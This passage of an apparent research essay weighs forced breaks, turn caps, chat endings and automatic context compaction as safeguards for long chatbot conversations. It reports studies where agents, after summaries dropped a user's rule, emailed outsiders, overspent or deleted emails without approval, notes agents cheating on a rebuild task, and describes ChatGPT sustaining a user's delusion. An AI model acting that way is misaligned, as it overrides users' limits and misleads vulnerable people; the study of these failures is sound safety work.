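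The other study followed 7,190 people who played on Norsk Tipping's gambling terminals, where an hour of play triggered a 90-second break. It compared them with similar players who had stopped just short of the hour. Those who had the break spent more over the next 24 hours. The two groups probably differed from the start, because people who play until a machine stops them are likely to be keener than people who stop by themselves. The later papers also give conflicting accounts of the next session. Hopfgartner and colleagues write that players bet more and played longer, while Auer and Griffiths write that neither changed significantly. Auer co-wrote the original study and both later papers.

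Auer and Griffiths's own study examined a much longer break with a different trigger. In August 2021, the online gambling company SkillOnNet began blocking British customers for 60 minutes after they had deposited money ten times in one day. Repeated deposits are a possible sign that a gambler is chasing losses. The researchers compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it.

| After ten deposits in one day | Before the rule | With the 60-minute break |
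|---|---|---|
| Deposited again that day | 73% | 32% |
| Bet again that day | 99.9% | 55% |
| Deposited the next day | 58% | 59% |
| Bet the next day | 66% | 71% |

This is by far the largest effect of any break described here. The players had just deposited money to gamble with, and nearly half didn't bet it that day. Some of the drop is automatic, because someone who makes a tenth deposit at half past eleven at night can't make an eleventh before midnight, whatever the break does to their state of mind. The study also had no randomly chosen control group, so some other change in August may have contributed to the drop.

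The benefit was gone by the next day. Players were as likely as before to deposit and slightly more likely to bet, and about three weeks later Auer and Griffiths found no difference in how much they gambled. It isn't clear whether the rule drove customers away. In the results section, 48.9% of blocked players were still active at the end of the period, compared with 41.2% of similar players before the rule. But in the discussion section, Auer and Griffiths swap the two figures and conclude that the break reduced loyalty.

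Michael Auer, who worked on all of these studies except the one with students, is affiliated with neccton, a company that sells player-protection software to gambling operators. The operators supplied the data, and the data from the Norwegian experiment are not public. Auer's ties give him a reason to hope that breaks work and that customers don't mind them. Still, the papers plainly report two findings that wouldn't help sell the software. The effects faded, and longer breaks didn't reduce how much players bet when they returned any more than short ones did.

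### What a break does in a chat

A forced gambling break takes up time but leaves the game as it was, so a gambler who returns after 30 seconds faces the same risk as before. A quick return is a smaller problem for a reset like Bing's cap, which took up hardly any time but removed the context.

If stretching a break from 90 seconds to 15 minutes doesn't change how much people bet, clicking a broom icon to clear the context probably won't weaken a user's belief that they have made a historic discovery. A provider could clear the context and also make the user wait, but none of these studies tested that combination, and a wait would make some of the objections to forcing a limit on users more serious.

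### Other chats that end whether the user likes it or not

ChatGPT has shown users a notice that their conversation has reached its maximum length and that they can continue in a new chat. This is in principle a hard cap, but it comes far too late to be a safeguard, since one conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs of delusional users ran to 5,067 messages.

Anthropic lets some Claude models end conversations, mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare that abuse could harm. When it announced the feature for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, it said Claude should use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect a persistently abusive user had failed, or when the user asked Claude to end the chat. Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

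When Claude ends a chat, the user can't send more messages in it but can open a new one immediately. They can also edit one of their earlier messages and continue from that point, so someone determined to get a harmful answer could discard only the part where Claude became firm. Ending the chat is weak protection for users, but Anthropic designed the feature for a different purpose.

Character.AI went much further with its younger users. In October 2025, after lawsuits accusing it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for everyone under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these users to two hours of chat a day and then reduce the limit. About 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users were under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

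Explaining the limit in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company said regulators and others had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the harm comes from spending hours with a well-behaved chatbot, a context reset can't prevent it, because the user can keep chatting afterward.

The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. The company announced a new age-checking system alongside the ban, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about it from the start. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes the enforcement as weak and signing up with a false age as easy. Its evidence that minors still get in is anecdotal.

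### Cutting off someone who needs help

The most serious objection to any forced ending is that it may come at the worst moment. A turn cap could end the chat right after a user writes that they want to die. The user might not feel able to repeat this in the new chat, which would then lack the disclosure, as in the earlier example of the woman who asks about a new home for her dog.

People attached to a chatbot may also suffer from losing it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. The cases include Character.AI's restrictions on minors, and safety or legal compliance was a reason in half of them. For 19 cases, the researchers analyzed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used posts about films, mental health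 and Amazon's Alexa to account for general changes in mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes, and grief-related language became more intense.

The average in these results is a poor guide to changes that users accepted because, apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, the list included only cases where users had reacted badly. The researchers measured the share of posts that expressed distress, which rises if upset people post more, even when nobody has become more upset. They did not measure benefits, and a teenager who slept better after losing access to a chatbot would probably not have written about it on Reddit.

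Even so, the distress should be taken seriously. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from or concern teenagers using AI companions. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls the Character.AI ban a much-needed intervention but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell".

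How a company handles an ending seems to affect how users react. In Do and colleagues' analysis, reactions tended to be worse when the change removed something people relied on to maintain the relationship, and when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. They also cite an experiment in which warning people before an immersive AI conversation ended reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those most attached.

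A cap on turns is much milder than the loss of a companion, because the user can open another chat with the same model. Warning the user a few turns ahead and keeping the old text available would make it milder still. For someone in crisis, it is better not to apply the cap at all, as Anthropic decided for Claude. The provider then has to detect the crisis, and a provider that can do this reliably has less need for a cap.

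### Ordinary work, and the charge of paternalism

Most long chats are harmless. Someone revising a thesis chapter or debugging a program may need a hundred turns, and most messages in real multi-turn conversations depend on something said earlier. A five-turn cap would make these users explain the task repeatedly. People already complain about reaching the far higher limit in the workplace version of Copilot.

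A low cap can still make sense for a product with a narrow purpose. Microsoft launched Bing Chat as part of a search engine, and a search rarely takes more than five turns. When testers began to use Bing Chat for entertainment and open-ended exploration, the cap became a nuisance.

Adults may also object that a company has no business deciding when they have talked enough. This objection is strong against a daily limit or a ban, but weaker against a compulsory reset, since the user can return to the same topic seconds later. Microsoft could also reply that it was restricting its own faulty product and not its customers, because nobody is entitled to a conversation that the model can no longer follow. But this reply works only if length causes the fault. If pressure and subject matter cause most of the failures, as the evidence suggests, a cap on turns interrupts the thesis writer to prevent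 a problem she doesn't have.

With children, paternalism is much easier to defend. The practical difficulty is to identify them without making every adult prove their age.

### Going elsewhere, or starting again at once

Users may respond to a forced limit by moving to a service without one. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) reports that after China introduced new rules for AI companions, some users tried to move their companions to other platforms by copying over character descriptions, system prompts and whole conversation histories. If the companion was delusional, this would rebuild the same context on a service that might have weaker safeguards.

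The copies often disappointed users. One said the companion "felt like someone different" after the move. This suggests that copying the text to a different model doesn't fully restore the old behavior.

Other users stay with the service. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that relatively few of the people protesting OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o wrote about moving to another service. Many depended on ChatGPT for work or study, or felt that the companion belonged to that platform, so they campaigned to get the model back. The Norwegian gamblers mostly stayed too, although a 15-minute break gives people much less reason to leave than the loss of a companion. A mild limit on a product that people need will probably drive away few of them, but those few may be the ones the limit was meant for.

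A user who reaches the limit can open a new chat immediately, which is easier than switching to another chatbot. This does no harm if the user leaves the old conversation behind, but some of the delusional users in Moore and colleagues' study pasted a prepared message into each new chat to restore the chatbot's personality. A cap would make them do this more often, which is tedious but would hardly stop them. The provider could check for such messages at the start of a chat, or keep the model's safeguards strong enough that the messages don't work.

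### Limits that respond to risk

A limit triggered by signs of danger would not interrupt most long chats. The British gambling break used this kind of trigger, applying to people who had made ten deposits in a day rather than to everyone who had played for an hour. It had a larger effect than the Norwegian breaks, but it was also four times as long as the longest of them, so the trigger may not explain the difference.

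ChatGPT already responds to some risks without ending the conversation. According to Do and colleagues, it sends some sensitive messages, particularly those involving emotional distress, to a different model that reasons before it answers. This avoids abandoning a person in crisis, but some users complained that it interrupted established conversations and moved them off the model they preferred. Rerouting a message doesn't by itself remove the earlier turns.

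When danger is rare, most alarms from an imperfect risk trigger will be false. Suppose that 1,000 of every million chats are dangerous, and that a trigger catches 80% of those but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 800 dangerous chats and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the chats it interrupts will be dangerous. If a fifth of all chats would have gone beyond five turns, a five-turn cap would interrupt 200,000 chats, compared with the trigger's 10,790.

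With odds like these, the forced step should be only a minor inconvenience to an innocent user. Opening a new chat, with a short explanation and the old conversation still readable, would take the 9,990 a minute or two. Locking them out for an hour, as the gambling company did, would be hard to justify on the same evidence. Users would also have less reason to feel accused if the detector reacted to the chatbot's messages instead of theirs, as Adler's analysis of Allan Brooks's conversation suggests it could.

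## Does automatic context pruning remove the danger or the rules?

Automatic context pruning shortens a conversation without asking the user, so it avoids both the low uptake of optional resets and the annoyance of a hard cap. But it starts when the text gets too long, whatever the text contains. It also tends to keep the conversation's goal but lose the rules for pursuing it. In one set of experiments with AI agents, a single compaction raised the rule-breaking rate from 0% to 30%.

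### How the software shortens a conversation

With truncation, the software leaves out the oldest messages before each reply until the rest fit a token budget. On the free plan of Percy Chat, a small chat product, that budget is about 12,000 tokens, according to its *Message length and context limits*. The newest message always stays. The user can still see the whole conversation on screen, including messages the model no longer receives.

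A second method clears old tool outputs, such as the contents of files that an agent has opened. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested a version that keeps the last exchange and about 40,000 tokens of the most recent outputs, and replaces each older output with a short placeholder. The tool's name and the request to it remain, so the agent can usually run the tool again. Anthropic's sample settings for developers start clearing at 30,000 tokens and keep the three latest tool uses. Clearing tool outputs leaves the user's claims and the model's agreement in place, so it would do little about a conversation that has become harmful.

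In compaction, the software sends the conversation to a model with a request for a summary, then replaces the old turns with that summary. What the summary keeps depends heavily on the request. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Anthropic's documentation, a request for anything that would help the model continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

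The summary stays short however long the conversation is. One model that Wang and colleagues tested wrote summaries averaging 672 tokens for histories of 10,000 tokens and 857 tokens for histories of 100,000. Across their tests, the longer histories shrank by a factor of 182 on average. The summary of a long chat therefore has to cover far more text in about the same space, which leaves less room for a sentence from the first day.

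### When pruning starts

Wang and colleagues write the usual trigger as a simple condition:

length of the conversation ≥ α × size of the context window

Here α is a fraction that the developer chooses. Programming tools typically use 90% to 95%, according to Salle and colleagues. The condition does not depend on what the text is about.

If a turn takes 400 tokens, a one-million-token window holds 2,500 turns, or about 83 hours of conversation at one turn every two minutes. Most of the decline in Salmani and Lewis's tests had happened by the sixth reply, which would come after about 2,400 tokens, or less than 0.3% of the window. At two messages per turn, even the longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs of delusional users, with 5,067 messages, would only just have filled the window.

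Smaller context windows fill sooner. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a total of 27,000 tokens for free users of GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier default model in ChatGPT. The system prompt, any memories and the reply share that space with the conversation, which leaves room for fewer than 70 turns of 400 tokens. Free users may therefore get much more pruning than people on expensive plans, although nobody chose this difference for safety reasons.

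### A rule that disappears

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an office assistant with a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company. A user asks it to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer, and it refuses. It then works through files and long threads until the software compacts the history into a summary, which records the state of the work but omits the rule. When the user asks again, the assistant sends the contract to the lawyer, although the model and the request are the same.

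Chen tested this with nine tasks and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each run began with a rule, continued with harmless work, and ended with a request that the model could carry out only by breaking the rule. A program then checked the model's action, for instance by reading the recipient's address. The tools were simulated, so no emails went out.

With the full history in the context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of runs. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 broke it 59% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 4%, and GLM-5.1 never. The paper divides its 1,323 runs among seven conditions, so the overall full-history and one-compaction rates each come from 189 runs.

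Losing the rule seems to have caused the violations. Models never broke the rule in the 90 runs where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it was missing. Those counts include some runs in which Chen had deliberately made the rule easier to lose, but a recheck of 81 compacted runs gave almost the same result, 0% and 40%. Chen also edited the summaries for GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when it was missing and never when it was put back.

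Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke local rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries, but in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's.

Some rules were much more fragile than others:

| What the rule forbids | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Writing emails in a language other than English | 67 |
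| Emailing people outside the company | 62 |
| Spending more than $100 | 43 |
| Deleting a live database | 14 |
| Reading a secret access key | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's Social Security number | 0 |
| Switching off security logs | 0 |

A model can know a company's spending limit only from its context, but it has learned in training to be careful with Social Security numbers, and no summary can remove that. Violations rose by 50 points on average for local rules like the spending limit and by 6 points for norms learned in training.

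For chat users, this is partly reassuring. A model's refusal to help with a weapon doesn't depend on a sentence that a summary might lose. The provider's instructions are fairly safe too. In a test with three models, violations didn't rise after compaction when the rule was in the system prompt, which compaction didn't change, but they rose by 50 points when the same rule was a standing instruction from the user.

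Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15 words to 300, so a product that writes longer summaries would probably lose fewer rules than in the headline result.

### How many rules survive?

Wang and colleagues started from a Meta researcher's report that an AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30.

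Only 25 of the summaries still contained the instruction. According to the published counts, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was kept (8%), so a model can also ignore a rule that is still in its context. The 37% rate is very close to Chen's 38%, although the models and tasks were different.

They then built a larger test called CONPACT, which Salle and colleagues cite under its earlier name, COMPINT. On average, 17% of the users' instructions survived compaction. In one part of the test, which imitates ordinary chat, the researchers joined about 128 real WildChat conversations on similar topics into one chat of 100,000 tokens and added an instruction to the first message. Summaries by open-weight models kept the instruction at most 3.3% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries, which covered chats of 220,000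 tokens, kept it 28.3% of the time with one summary prompt and 6.7% with another that had a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

Wang and colleagues also asked a model a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the instruction. A model that guessed would be right about half the time.

| What the model read in the chat test | Answers that obeyed the instruction |
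|---|---|
| Full chat, without the instruction | 51.2% |
| Full chat, with the instruction at the start | 59.2% |
| Shortened chat | 53.9% |
| Shortened chat, with the instruction added at the end | 94.4% |

The second row shows that avoiding compaction doesn't reliably protect a user's limits either. With every turn still in the context, the instruction improved the answers by only eight points, because hundreds of later turns followed it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* found a similar decline over far fewer turns. Across 12 models, compliance with "don't" rules fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with "do" rules stayed at 100%. Each reply that obeys a "do" rule becomes an example for the next reply, but obeying a "don't" rule adds no such example to the conversation.

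Salle and colleagues used stronger models and more realistic work. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no wrapping of the original. On average, the first summary lost 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth lost 1.93, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Once a rule is missing from one summary, the next summary can't recover it.

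Part of the later rise may come from the mix of models. The OpenAI models compacted more often, so they account for a larger share of the late summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per compaction, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The lost rules didn't cause the cheating that the researchers saw, because it had started before the first compaction.

Results were better in 44 real programming sessions. Salle and colleagues found 269 instructions that still applied when the software compacted the history into summaries, and 81% of them survived. The summaries left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

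The 81% and the 17% conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues stated each instruction once, at the start of a very long and largely unrelated text. Real users' instructions usually concern the job in progress, and the largest group in the programming sessions described the product itself. The limits a worried chat user might set are closer to instructions about how to work, and more than a third of those disappeared even in the real sessions.

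Developers could easily miss the problem, because an agent can do its job well without the rules. For the two main models with million-token windows, task scores barely changed whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents could reread their own files to recover most of what they had lost, but the rules were not in those files. Most of what a user says in an ordinary chat isn't in a file either.

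### Putting the rules back

Chen's remedy is pinning. The software stores the rules separately, leaves them out of the text to be summarized, and inserts them word for word after every compaction. In the main experiment, pinning brought violations back to zero and used about 47 tokens. The models completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rules were just in the full history, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

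The software can pin the rules only after they have been identified. Wang and colleagues used a small separate model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list. In the chat test, 90.3% of the instructions reached the list, and 93.4% of the answers obeyed the instructions when the list was attached to the summary. Merely asking for the rules in the summary prompt preserved at most 37.6% of them. A shortened chat with a pinned list also did far better than the full chat in the table above, so good pruning could be safer than none.

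Pinning could also make earlier pruning practical. Wang and colleagues found that more instructions survived when the history was short, which favors a low threshold for pruning. But a low threshold means more compactions, and in Chen's tests violations rose from 0% to 78% over four compactions. Storing the rules outside the summary makes the number of compactions matter much less.

A pinned list would not solve every problem. The sleepless driver from the beginning never gave the model a rule. He only mentioned that he hadn't slept for two nights, and Wang and colleagues' small model is instructed to skip background facts. OpenAI's safety summaries are better suited to facts, but this fact falls outside their scope.

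The list could also preserve harmful instructions. Somebody in a delusional spiral might tell the chatbot never to doubt the discovery, or always to speak as a conscious being. A system that pins every lasting instruction the user gives about the model's behavior would restore both after every compaction. A provider would have to pin requests for caution but not requests for agreement.

### What happens to the danger?

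These experiments mostly involved agents doing office work or programming, using models that are no longer the best available. None tested delusions or people in crisis. But summaries work the same way in chat, keeping what the next step seems to need.

A man with a history of manic episodes might write on the first day, "If I say I don't need sleep anymore, tell me to call my doctor," and then talk only about his business plan for the next few weeks. A summary of the chat might describe the plan in detail but omit his request, because no reply has used it. If he later says he has stopped sleeping, the model would have only its general training to rely on.

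The same summary could preserve a delusion, because the delusion is what the conversation is about. With one of the prompts that Wang and colleagues tested, the model summarizes the user's goal, the key decisions and the next steps. A summary of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT might have listed developing his formula as the goal and warning the National Security Agency as the next step. It would not have had to include whether the formula worked. In the memory tests by Bensal and colleagues, the extracted notes often kept the user's mistaken view and left out the assistant's objections, and a compaction summary could do the same.

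When a delusion develops over a long conversation, truncation removes the ordinary turns from before it began and keeps the latest ones, where the delusion is most developed.

Brooks's case suggests that pruning on its own doesn't break a delusion. A million words is roughly 1.3 million tokens, and even a year later, the largest context window OpenAI listed for ChatGPT was 400,000 tokens. If this was all one chat, ChatGPT must have left out or shortened much of it by the end. The delusion still lasted around three weeks. Brooks helped sustain it by bringing the same belief to every new message, and ChatGPT's memory may have helped too.

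Pruning might help more with weakened refusals. It could remove dozens of repeated demands and half-concessions while leaving the model's trained reluctance in place. Shnaidman's neutral summary restored most of the models, but a product's summary might list the harmful request as an unfinished task. This would be fairly easy to test by compacting conversations like those of Salmani and Lewis at different points and comparing the next replies.

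### Are users told?

Anthropic tells users about Claude's automatic summaries, which apply on paid plans with code execution switched on. Users may see a notice that Claude is "organizing its thoughts". Where automatic summaries don't apply, Anthropic says users may instead see an error that suggests starting a new conversation. The notice is better than nothing, but it doesn't mention that an instruction may have been lost. Claude's access to the full chat history helps only if something prompts Claude to search it, and a model that has lost a rule may have no sign that anything is missing.

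OpenAI is less clear about ChatGPT. Its pricing page explained what takes up space in the context window but not what happens to old turns once the window is full. An earlier help page listed the window size for each plan, but its figure for free users was 16,000 tokens, while the pricing page gave 27,000. OpenAI's current guide, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, explains models and usage limits at length but doesn't mention context windows.

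Developers who build products on OpenAI's models know that compaction happens, because they switch it on, but they can't read the result. It comes back encrypted, and OpenAI's *Compaction* describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A developer who wants to know whether a safety rule survived compaction has to test the model's behavior.

Google has also faced complaints. Android Authority reported that the Gemini app seemed to forget earlier parts of conversations, and argued that Google could be far more open about how a model's context window differs from the one in the chat app. Percy Chat explains its truncation on a help page, but adds that "Trimming is invisible in the chat", so users have to find that page to learn about it.

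Software can let users see and control compaction, as a chat tool at Dartmouth College does. According to Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction*, users can turn compaction on or off, choose how full the window must be before it starts, and view and edit the resulting summary. A user who reads the summary can notice that an instruction is missing and put it back. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the share of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30% to 13%. But users have no reason to repeat an instruction unless they know that the software has just shortened the conversation.
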